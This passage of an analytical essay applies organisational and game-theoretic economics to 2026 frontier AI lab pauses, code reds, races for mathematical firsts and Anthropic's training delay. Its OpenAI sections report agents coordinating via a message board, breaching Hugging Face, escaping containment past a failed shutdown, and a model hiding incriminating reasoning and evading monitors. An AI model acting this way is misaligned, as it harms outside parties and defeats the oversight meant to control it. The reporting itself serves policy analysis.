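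The framework would also have missed the earlier danger. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that took part in the breach, was rated only High, the tier below Critical. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model of comparable scale. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This order of events fits Cyert and March's account of organisations, in which an organisation has a bad experience and then writes the procedure that would have dealt with it.

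### What it took to restart

OpenAI stopped and restarted some of its work at least four times that summer and autumn:

| What went wrong | What OpenAI stopped | What came before the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected failures by a long-running model, made public on 20 July | Internal access to the model | New tests, training and monitoring |
| Agents disabled a shared service, 4 July | Cybersecurity tests | Known weaknesses blocked; tests back on 7 July |
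| Breach of Hugging Face, discovered on 19–20 July | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models for deployment; the largest run until 28 August | New security and safety requirements |
| Another escape, 20 September | Training, evaluations and tool use for the most capable models | Stronger isolation and further attacks on its own defences; training back on 1 October |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the long-running model and how staff used the failures to build new checks before restoring limited access.

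In each case OpenAI made a repair before restarting. The early July repair is a clear example of searching near the symptom, since the security team fixed the service that had crashed. Rebuilding it also wiped the agents' message board, but this was a side effect, as the leaders handling the incident didn't know what the board was for. Nobody had yet asked why the agents were cooperating. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI searched much more widely. It looked at how training had rewarded cheating, began teaching models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and expanded its monitoring of their written reasoning.

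It is harder to say whether anyone had shown the risk to be low. On 18 August, OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment before proceeding with the large run, so it wanted more than a repair. It repeated this on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two days later it restarted the run, saying that the requirements were in place. It may also have had good evidence about the model's behaviour, but requirements for a training environment are procedures, and meeting them doesn't establish how a more capable model will behave there.

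OpenAI offered much more evidence for releasing Astra. In a test it modelled on the breach, models faced very hard tasks and could attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59%. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it was flagged about half as often for serious misbehaviour.

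All these figures compare Astra with its predecessor, as expected when an aspiration level is drawn from the past. That predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a low standard because it had taken part in the breach. Even so, Astra was worse on one measure. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released Astra. This wording fits satisficing, though any release decision requires some judgement of what is sufficient.

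The September escape also showed that what people and machines do can differ greatly from a written procedure. Since August, staff had been expected to halt a run if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

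OpenAI's standards have so far shown little sign of slipping in the way the updating rule allows. The September halt was broader than July's although the known harm was much smaller, and the company cut frontier training off from the internet before resuming. The rule assumes that performance stays constant and nobody is reminded of it. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was disclosing dozens of further incidents, each of which was a reminder, so a long period without them would be a better test.

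### Code red

Laboratories also react to alarms by speeding up. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks *The New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google reassigned staff from research, trust and safety, and other departments to develop AI products for release. In January 2023 the newspaper reported that the company would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take and had created a "green lane" to speed up fairness and ethics reviews of new products. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, later said that he had not issued a code red himself.

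Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. An advertisement for it contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

Three years later the companies' positions were reversed. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 to excellent reviews, and on 1 December Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a code red to improve ChatGPT. According to *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Information*, he postponed work on advertising, on AI agents for health and shopping, and on Pulse, a personal assistant that prepares a daily briefing. He encouraged staff to move temporarily to the ChatGPT effort and called for a daily meeting of those responsible for it. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, though its executives said work on the model had begun long before the memo.

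OpenAI and Google each fell below their aspiration level overnight because the comparison with a rival changed. ChatGPT was no worse in December 2025 than in October, and Google's search engine had not deteriorated in 2022. A race model can explain why a company speeds up when its lead shrinks. It explains the suddenness less well, because Google's researchers had built their own chatbots and knew roughly what the technology could do, yet the whole company paid attention only after a competitor succeeded.

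A code red and a safety pause work in much the same way. When a problem alarms leaders, they move people and computing power to it, delay other work, and resume normal business once the problem seems to be under control. Which work they delay depends on the problem. In December 2025, OpenAI mostly delayed new commercial products, and the reported list of delayed work included no safety work. In August 2026, it paused frontier training and gave safety and alignment jobs priority for the new secure environments. OpenAI could therefore rush in the winter and pause in the summer without deciding how much speed to give up for safety. A forecaster who had seen only one of these episodes would have badly misjudged the company.

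### New information and legal risk

Much of this is consistent with the single-player explanation, which doesn't require the company to follow its own written rule. A real breach is better evidence than a test score, and resuming after a repair can be rational because the repair lowers the risk. With the figures used earlier, a maximiser would have stopped and restarted just as OpenAI did.

The single-player model explains the weeks before the breach less well. It assumes that whatever one part of OpenAI knows, the whole company knows. In late May, somebody inside OpenAI already knew that agents were using the message board and reaching the internet, but OpenAI's leaders didn't learn what the message board meant until after the attack. OpenAI has itself identified weaknesses in how it passed warnings upwards, and responded by clarifying who may stop a run and who may approve its restart,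 which a single player would not need to do.

The May warnings were arguably too ambiguous to justify an expensive halt. That argument is weaker for 27 June, when staff had linked the suspicious activity to agents using the message board and still let the test run. Their decision may have been sensible given what they knew, but they made it as on-call security staff, and nobody asked them to weigh continuing the test against the chance of an attack on another company.

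Liability would explain why OpenAI stopped training only after an outsider had been harmed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes its approach to risk as informed by frontier safety laws, and covers some internal uses of models that might get around human oversight. By the time of the September halt, the company also faced a Senate investigation. But the earlier pause of access to the long-running model followed failures in internal use, with no outside victim on record, so OpenAI didn't need the prospect of a lawsuit to stop something. Liability may still have mattered a good deal to the pauses that cost the company more than that one did.

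Antitrust law makes pausing alone easier in one respect than pausing jointly, because a company that halts its own training isn't coordinating with anyone. According to TechSpot, Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow the industry helped bring on an antitrust lawsuit.

The two explanations differ most in what they predict about a danger that has not yet caused an incident. A maximiser would stop for a convincing argument or a bad test result. The behavioural theory predicts that a laboratory will find it much harder to stop for either of these than for an accident, even one that provides the same information. OpenAI's halt of some Astra work on 7 August supports the maximiser explanation, although it came less than three weeks after the company had discovered a breach by other models, when everyone was already paying attention to containment.

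The behavioural theory has its own weakness, because an analyst can choose the aspiration level after a laboratory has reacted and then explain the reaction as a response to falling short of it. To predict a reaction, the analyst has to say beforehand which measures the laboratory's leaders watch and what score would alarm them.

### A short pause in a close race

Prediction 1 is that a laboratory with a small lead is more likely to break a pause pledge. OpenAI's lead, if it had one, was small. Patience (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, notes that Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in most of the comparisons OpenAI published, but a company chooses which comparisons to publish. OpenAI paused anyway. Altman said that getting safety right was "more important than any company's momentum", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face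 Breach*. He also said that the industry would eventually need common safety standards and that OpenAI would act by itself until they existed, according to *突发！OpenAI下一代模型Astra项目生变* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

This is mild evidence against the prediction, because two weeks is a short delay. A laboratory one month ahead of its rival would still have been two weeks ahead afterwards, even if it had stopped all research while the rival continued at full speed, and OpenAI did not stop all of its research. The lasting safeguards may cause longer delays. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. A ten-week job consisting entirely of such work would now take twelve weeks on the same chips. OpenAI accepted that slowdown on every covered run, with no promise that Google or Anthropic would do the same.

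The code reds give Prediction 1 some support. Both companies hurried when a rival caught up or pulled ahead, and Google loosened its reviews to move faster. But a rival's launch triggered the code reds, so a forecaster should watch the release calendar as well as the size of the lead. An impressive model release by Google in the second week of August 2026, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, would have been revealing.

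Under Prediction 3, a laboratory drops an unenforced unilateral pledge when the pledge begins to bind. When the Preparedness Framework began to bind on 7 August, OpenAI kept the framework and paused the Astra work that fell short of the new requirements, although it had yet to confirm the Critical rating. A crude version of the prediction fails here, as it did when Anthropic switched on its stronger safeguards in 2025.

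But OpenAI's pledge was much easier to keep than the one Anthropic withdrew. It required OpenAI to stop until it had safeguards that it judged suitable, which took about three weeks. Anthropic expected that meeting its own standard might mean stopping for years. OpenAI would face a comparable choice if a model reached a Critical tier for which nobody knew how to build the safeguards and no procedural fix was possible within the month.

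## The contest for mathematical firsts, 2025 to 2026: prestige as a payoff

On 1 September 2026, four days after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, its researchers set an unreleased model to work on the most famous open problems in mathematics, after hearing a rumour that somebody else had solved two of them. Eighty-eight hours later, the model's agents had a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the problem's $1 million prize. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the text the agents generated across all the problems would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price.

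A single profit-maximising player could easily have made the same decision. For a few million dollars, OpenAI got headlines around the world, which help to win customers, investors and recruits. The work may also improve the product, since the industry sees theorem-proving as a key to more general reasoning, according to Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*. On this account, prestige is a kind of advertising, and an estimate of profit already includes it.

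Alternatively, people in these companies may want to be first for its own sake. Winning the race would then be worth more to them than the profit it brings, and a laboratory might refuse a pause even if it would be good for its profits.

### Why science rewards whoever is first

Scientists have long fought over who discovered something first, as Newton and Leibniz did over the calculus. The sociologist Robert Merton studied these disputes in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957). He noticed that modest scientists fought too, and that bystanders with nothing to gain joined in on their behalf, so vanity was a poor explanation. He thought scientists fought because the rules of science require them to give their findings away and let them keep only the recognition for them.

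In *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994), the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David explained why recognition goes to the first discoverer. A second discovery of the same thing adds little knowledge, and it is hard to measure how hard the losers worked. Rewarding only the winner also encourages scientists to publish quickly, but it gives rivals a reason to hide their progress until they are ready to publish. They also can't split the credit afterwards as two companies might split a market.

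In *Scooped!*, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein measured what the runner-up loses in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins. Structural biologists deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, which can keep a structure confidential for a time. Hill and Stein could therefore compare winners and losers among teams that had independently deposited the same structure before either result was public. Losers were slightly less likely to publish, were 18% less likely to get into a top-ten journal, and received 20% fewer citations than winners. The losers therefore lost much less than the priority rule implies, and less than the biologists surveyed by Hill and Stein expected.

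Their other study, *Race to the Bottom*, used the same database to study how competition affects the work. Hill and Stein used what biologists already knew about each protein to predict how important its structure would be. The more promising structures attracted more teams, who finished them faster and at lower quality by the database's measures. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that the race to publish caused the haste. Hill and Stein estimated that improving the rushed structures had cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

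Scientists also give up money for a chance at recognition. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern compared the job offers each biologist received, so that differences in ability would not distort the result. Employers that let their researchers publish offered about a quarter less pay.

If AI researchers are similar to biologists, a pause could have a cost that race models omit. Suppose a researcher who could earn $400,000 in a routine job accepts $300,000 for the chance to make famous discoveries. A laboratory that took this chance away from 1,000 such researchers would have to spend another $100 million a year on salaries or expect some of them to leave. But frontier laboratories pay very well, so their researchers may be accepting a smaller pay cut than biologists do.

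### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

The laboratories were already arguing over priority in July 2025. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which left the companies only the order of their announcements to dispute. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, the day of the closing ceremony, and Google DeepMind followed two days later. Demis Hassabis said his company had waited because the organisers wanted the students to receive their acclaim first. OpenAI replied that an organiser had asked it only to wait until the ceremony was over. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, said that his organisation could not validate the companies' methods.

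In 2026 the companies moved on to problems that had defeated professional mathematicians:

| Date | Result | Who |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about points exactly one unit apart | An internal OpenAI model |
| 8 September | The Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time | An internal OpenAI model |
| 6 October | 372 results, including the Unique Games Conjecture, on problems that are hard even to approximate | OpenAI |
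| 26 October | The local smoothing conjecture, on how sharply waves can focus; half of the Yang–Mills problem, on the physics of the strong nuclear force | OpenAI |
| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis, on how prime numbers are distributed | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude |
| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem | Anthropic, then OpenAI later the same day |

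The rumour that prompted OpenAI to act in September was about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. The two had spent almost a year on related equations, using both Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had made a breakthrough on 15 August. They rushed out their results the night before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster apologised for the poor write-ups, saying he would have liked weeks to make them readable but outside pressure had prevented it.

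*OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports Buckmaster's allegation that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because he worked for Anthropic. OpenAI says it offered a joint announcement recognising the pair's priority. According to Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck denied that their work had influenced OpenAI's proof, though the method resembled theirs. OpenAI conceded that it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

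Altman said of the rumoured success, "we were curious if ours could do it too". A rumour was enough to start a race, which fits Armstrong and colleagues' finding that laboratories can behave worse when they know a rival is close. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who also hurried to publish their own milestone because they had heard that an AI proof was coming.

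Haste also affected the laboratories' work. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on Unique Games for years. She found the proof so badly written that she could not read it without AI help, and she thought many of its citations were irrelevant. Alpöge published his Riemann proof without a formal paper, as 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Because Lean catches errors, the haste mainly harmed readability and credit to earlier work. No comparable tool checks whether an AI system is safe, so a race to build AI systems could do more damage.

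The results of 23 November show how little time separates these companies. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic published first and proved the stronger result. The two proofs nevertheless seem to use similar techniques. OpenAI had needed 17 hours to translate its Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, so it was probably well advanced on this one before Anthropic published. Scientists often treat discoveries made on the same day as simultaneous, so OpenAI had good reason not to wait until the next week.

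### Companies as authors

In Merton's account, recognition belongs to people, but the paper on the unit distance problem lists only "OpenAI" as its author. When a blogger named the researchers involved, Bubeck objected that the whole company had earned the credit, according to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026). Anthropic lists Claude as an author, as Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves authorship for humans. Others refused to sign because they think an AI system that produces a valid proof may deserve authorship, according to Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*.

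A company that signs as a single author looks more like the single player of a race model, but its researchers may still want credit for themselves. Alpöge messaged Dario Amodei to ask about going public, then announced the Riemann proof on his personal website. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026) quotes him calling the timing "horrible" but adding, "I just could not live if I waited even longer". This is an unusually direct statement of the wish to be first, and it came from an employee rather than the company.

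Many mathematicians dislike the contest. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration, reproduced in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They add that rushed announcements leave no time to isolate new ideas or cite earlier work. More than 7,000 people had signed within a week, according to *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Proofs and Prompts also published a dissent by Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who thought AI proofs continued a long history of mathematicians changing what they count as understanding.

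The declaration came from the people whose respect should matter most to anyone seeking scientific prestige. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI published 372 more results on the recommendation of an advisory group that included the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers, who had declined to sign the declaration, and Edward Witten. Complaints about credit continued in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), in which Douglas, Gross and colleagues accepted the proof but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it. OpenAI therefore seems to want some mathematicians' approval, but not enough to stop competing. It may care more about how it looks to investors, recruits and the public, who can more easily tell who solved a famous problem than who improved the field's understanding of it.

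### Prestige in the race model

In the earlier game between two laboratories, the threshold for a stable mutual pause was W/(W + D), or 10% with W = 1 and D = 9. Suppose the first laboratory to build superintelligence also gains prestige worth 2. W rises to 3, and the threshold becomes 3/(3 + 9), or 25%. Two laboratories that both put the danger at 15% could sustain a pause in the original game, but each would break it if the prestige were added.

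Prestige also means that the laboratories need more trust in each other to pause. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30%, which is above both thresholds, and that losing the race still lowers a laboratory's payoff by 1. Without prestige, a laboratory should pause if it is at least 26% confident that its rival will, but prestige raises that minimum to 70%.

If the winner's prestige takes nothing from the loser, the extra value can also remove the prisoner's dilemma. When both laboratories build, each can expect (1 − p) × (3 − 1)/2 − 9p, which is 1 − 10p. This is positive when p, the chance of catastrophe, is below 10%. Both laboratories then prefer racing to a mutual pause, so neither would want an outside enforcer to impose one.

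These calculations assume that the first laboratory to build superintelligence gets all the prestige. In structural biology, the runner-up kept most of the citations. If the second laboratory to build superintelligence also kept some of the prestige, a laboratory would need less trust in its rival to pause. The 25% threshold would not change, because it depends only on what a laboratory gains by building while its rival has stopped.

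Now suppose the prestige goes to the first laboratory seen to act responsibly. This prize is worth 1 and is awarded as soon as a laboratory pauses, with an even chance for each if both pause together. Pausing together is then worth 0.5 to each laboratory, and breaking away is worth 1 − 10p, so the threshold falls from 10% to 5%. If the rival builds, pausing is still slightly better than building, because the prize is worth more than the expected loss of the race. Above 5%, each laboratory therefore does better by pausing whatever its rival does, so neither needs to trust the other.

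Prestige works less well as an incentive to pause if one laboratory pauses before the other. The leader takes the whole prize, and the follower faces the original game with its 10% threshold. At a danger of 7%, the leader pauses and the follower races. The prize could also reward announcing a pause more than maintaining it. If a laboratory keeps the admiration after it quietly restarts, it has more reason to announce a pause than to continue it. Critics who damage a laboratory's reputation when it restarts therefore support the pause as much as the people who applaud its start.

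### Which pauses cost a laboratory its firsts

A company that stops releasing models can still use them to achieve mathematical firsts. OpenAI used an internal model for both the unit distance and Navier–Stokes results, and described the one behind the Navier–Stokes proof as significantly more capable than Astra. Halting releases would have reduced its revenue without preventing those results. It would also have lost some of the credit it gets when outside researchers make discoveries with its released models. For example, Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues posted a long-sought algorithm for finding the minimum-weight network connecting a set of points, and wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated its main ideas.

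A halt to training damages prestige more, but slowly. The laboratory can keep using the models it has, but a rival that goes on training will eventually solve problems those models can't. If the companies are as close as they seemed on 23 November, a pause of even a few weeks could decide who gets a famous result. A laboratory would be most likely to break its pledge when it believed it was about to win.

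Stopping internal use would hurt soonest, because the Navier–Stokes effort had roughly 10,000 agents running. OpenAI's halt of 20 September covered any use of its most capable models with tools and lasted until 1 October. Aaronson's list of the October results links to several papers dated 23 to 25 September, during the halt. The agents may have found the proofs earlier, or OpenAI may have used models or methods that the halt allowed. OpenAI still published a historic batch of mathematics five days after the halt ended.

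The same people can want both mathematical firsts and a slowdown. Jakub Pachocki's essay calling for restraint appeared on 6 September, the day OpenAI finished verifying the Navier–Stokes proof. Axios reported that he wrote, "The idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd". He was writing about scaling up AI models, which a laboratory could slow down while its existing models worked on mathematics. Researchers might more readily accept a pause that explicitly allowed such work, although running thousands of powerful agents has its own dangers.

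### The founders on history and control

OpenAI's founders discussed their motives years before the contest, in emails that Musk's lawsuit made public. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later, he proposed a laboratory with the mission to "create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals.

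By September 2017 the founders were arguing about who would run a for-profit version of OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote that if the project succeeded, this negotiation would turn out to have been "the highest stakes conversation the world has seen". They told Musk, who later founded xAI, that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

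The people who wrote these emails plainly expected to make history, which is some evidence that a model should give extra value to coming first. But they mostly presented being first as a way to keep AGI away from somebody worse. Armstrong and colleagues' model represents that motive as enmity between teams. Better relations between companies or a credible promise to share control might reduce the enmity, but someone who wants to be remembered as the inventor of AGI would still want to get there first. The emails don't show how much each motive mattered, because the writers were trying to persuade partners and might not have admitted to wanting fame.

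### Telling prestige from publicity

Fame and money usually come together, so it is hard to tell from the mathematical contest which one the companies wanted. OpenAI's decision not to claim the $1 million prize is weak evidence that it wanted prestige, since the prize was smaller than the estimated cost and the publicity was worth much more. Its offer to recognise Buckmaster and Alpöge's priority suggests that it could accept not being the sole winner. However, Willison reports that OpenAI refused to have Alpöge as a co-author because of his employer, Anthropic. That refusal fits either motive, because a shared byline would have given Anthropic some of the prestige and publicity.

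The timing of the Riemann announcement is more informative. It came just after Anthropic's record-breaking sale of shares, whereas a company interested only in the share price would have preferred to announce it before. But securities law limits what companies can say around a sale, and a mistake in a hurried proof could have been disastrous. Alpöge said he couldn't bear to wait, which is better evidence of his own motives than of Anthropic's.

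A better test would be to look for firsts that a laboratory pursued even though it could not expect them to help sales, hiring or fundraising. Few prestigious results meet this condition. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so analysts could also check whether the share price rises after a famous proof. A rise would indicate how much investors valued the publicity, but not whether Anthropic wanted the proof for that reason. If the price did not move, prestige would be a somewhat more plausible motive.

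This makes Prediction 2, that mutual pausing can sustain itself above a certain risk, harder to test. Several leaders have put the danger at 10% or more without starting a mutual pause. Prestige could explain this by raising the threshold to 25%, but mistrust could also explain it. The mathematical contest doesn't support a prestige value as high as 2, which would make prestige worth twice as much as everything else about winning. The $15 million estimate is tiny compared with OpenAI's $250 billion order for computing power from Microsoft. Being first to AGI would presumably matter far more to these leaders than a theorem, but nobody has measured how much more.

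Prediction 4 is that a pause lowers profit or market value. A laboratory that halted releases might limit that loss through prestige, since OpenAI impressed the world with a model that nobody could buy. If a laboratory halted training, its researchers could object even if profits stayed intact, because a rival would prove the next great theorem. The prediction leaves out this objection, so a forecaster who found that a pause would pay for itself should also ask who at the laboratory expects to gain recognition from upcoming results.

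## Anthropic's training delay of November 2026: the economics of mission-driven firms

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn its pledge to pause. Amodei presented the delay as voluntary and wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted it.

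A company that cared only about profit could also have delayed its model. Anthropic wanted the time partly to protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, from theft, and weights are among the company's most valuable property. The delay also had political advantages. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a voter backlash against AI in that month's midterm elections, after which the Democrats' leader in the House was expected to make AI regulation a priority. A company that has already slowed itself is better placed to influence the new rules, and Anthropic used the same announcement to ask for laws that would slow its rivals too. A six-week delay also sacrifices little if most research continues in the meantime.

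Economists who study mission-driven firms accept all of this, but they also consider employees, customers and owners who want something besides money. A firm that needs such people may keep an expensive promise even if its leaders care only about profit.

### What Anthropic held back

In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* why AI companies should now slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because models were helping to build their successors. The second was his fear that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that by 2026 an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

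The September essay committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, which was to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further:

| What Anthropic limited | Terms | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks' delay, longer if safety and security are not good enough by January | Smaller-scale research |
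| General release of new frontier models | Paused until the filters that detect misuse improve | Sales of existing models |
| Internal use of one frontier model | Limited during further testing | Some internal use |
| Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | A 14-day wait after training, as an experiment | Research with older models |

According to Nolan, Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These transfers may be a bigger sacrifice than the delay, because moving researchers back after they have changed fields is harder than starting a training run in January.

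### What a believer is worth to an employer

In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak worked out what a firm gains from employees who share its purpose. These employees, called motivated agents, value the firm's mission for its own sake, and so work harder or for less money.

In a simple version of their model, a firm hires one worker for one project. The worker chooses an effort e, which is also the probability that the project succeeds, at a personal cost of e²/2. Success is worth π to the firm, which pays the worker a bonus b out of it. A motivated worker also gets a satisfaction worth θ from success. The worker therefore expects (b + θ)e − e²/2, which is highest when:

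e = b + θ

Belief in the mission and money both raise effort, so the firm can pay a believer less. It expects to keep (π − b)(b + θ), and the bonus that maximises this is:

b = (π − θ)/2

With π = 0.8, the results are as follows:

| | Motivated worker (θ = 0.4) | Unmotivated worker (θ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for success | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Effort, and chance of success | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Expected pay | 0.12 | 0.16 |
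| Firm's expected profit | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The motivated worker puts in 50% more effort for three-quarters of the pay. If the firm betrays the mission so badly that θ falls to zero, its profit falls by 0.20, which is more than half. Until the firm raises the bonus, the loss is 0.24, because a disillusioned worker on the old bonus makes an effort of only 0.20.

A selfish firm would therefore keep a promise to its staff as long as keeping it cost less than 0.20 per worker. Prediction 3, that a laboratory drops an unenforced pledge once the pledge starts to constrain it, could be wrong for such a firm because its employees would enforce the pledge.

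This simplified version has one worker, one period, no fixed wage and no competing job offers. The firm knows how motivated the worker is, and a betrayal destroys all the motivation at once. A disappointed researcher at a real laboratory might lose only a little enthusiasm, or might stay just as keen because the work is interesting. Everybody in the model also agrees on what the mission is.

Besley and Ghatak's full model includes competition between employers. Workers then tend to join organisations whose missions they share, which makes those organisations more productive. This matching can also make organisations conservative, since their staff would lose motivation if the mission changed. A laboratory might therefore find it hard to switch between building AI carefully and racing, whichever it had hired its staff to do.

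Jeffrey Carpenter and Erick Gong tested the effect of a shared mission in *Motivating Agents* (2016). Before the 2012 American presidential election, they asked students about their politics, then randomly assigned them to prepare letters for Barack Obama's or Mitt Romney's campaign. Keen people normally choose their employers, so without random assignment it is hard to separate the effect of a mission from the kind of person it attracts. Students working for the candidate they preferred produced roughly 70% more than those working for the other side. Paying by the letter mainly raised output among the mismatched students, partly making up for their lack of conviction.

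Stuffing envelopes for an hour is very different from training AI models for years. The mismatched students were also helping a candidate they opposed, whereas a disillusioned AI researcher may only have stopped caring. The experiment therefore probably overstates what a laboratory would lose by disappointing its staff, though it supports the idea that the laboratory would lose something.

Amodei's November essay offers some evidence from Anthropic. He wrote that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice, and that he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. He reported that after a few had done so, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. If he is right, good behaviour at one laboratory makes it harder for laboratories that behave badly to recruit. But he is describing his own company's success, and Mowshowitz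 (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may cite a practice because they want to seem like a good cultural fit. The companies they turn down would then overestimate how much the practice matters in recruiting.

### Owners who give up some of the gain

Motivated staff need a reason to believe that the owners won't exploit them. Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer argued in *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs* (2001) that a founder can give them one by choosing non-profit status, which bars the founder from taking the profits as cash.

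Suppose a founder could make an extra $10 million by quietly lowering quality after customers have paid, but would need $4 million to make up for the guilt and the damage to their reputation. The owner of an ordinary firm would lower quality and keep the $10 million. The head of a non-profit can enjoy the money only indirectly, through nicer offices or a bigger staff. If each dollar spent that way is worth 30 cents to them, they gain only $3 million, so they keep quality high. Customers, donors and employees who understand this will trust the non-profit more, so even a selfish founder may prefer to start one.

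Anthropic is a public benefit corporation that can pay profits to shareholders, so it has not made this promise. Its seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which might have a similar effect. A founder who cared nothing for the donated money would keep only $2 million of the $10 million, and so would not cut quality. A founder who valued donated dollars as much as kept ones would be just as tempted as an ordinary owner. The pledges therefore show that the founders don't want the money for themselves, but they are weak evidence that the founders would give up revenue to slow down, because someone with large plans for charity may want the company to be worth more.

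The economist Milton Friedman argued that companies should make money and let shareholders do good with it. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales reply that this works only if repairing a harm costs no more than avoiding it. One of their examples is a retailer that sells high-capacity gun magazines. Shareholders who worry about mass shootings could spend their dividends on gun control, but ending the sales would probably be more effective. Hart and Zingales suggest that shareholders should vote on such policies.

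Their argument applies well to AI. If a dangerous model causes a catastrophe, shareholders can't use their dividends to undo it. A shareholder who expects to lose $100 from a pause, and would pay $150 for the reduction in danger, should want the pause. So a company could serve its owners well by pausing, even if its share price falls.

### Who can keep Anthropic waiting

Anthropic's outside shareholders couldn't order a pause or prevent one. The company described its ownership in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the company created five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public.

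The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. A single share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders hold that share through their own company, so they can give away their other shares without losing control. Their control ends if the number of founders in that company stays below three for 90 days.

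*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the special share could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but that it also concentrates authority in a small group. The share would protect a decision to race just as well as a decision to pause. An investor who wanted more caution, like the shareholders Hart and Zingales have in mind, would have no more say than one who wanted more revenue.

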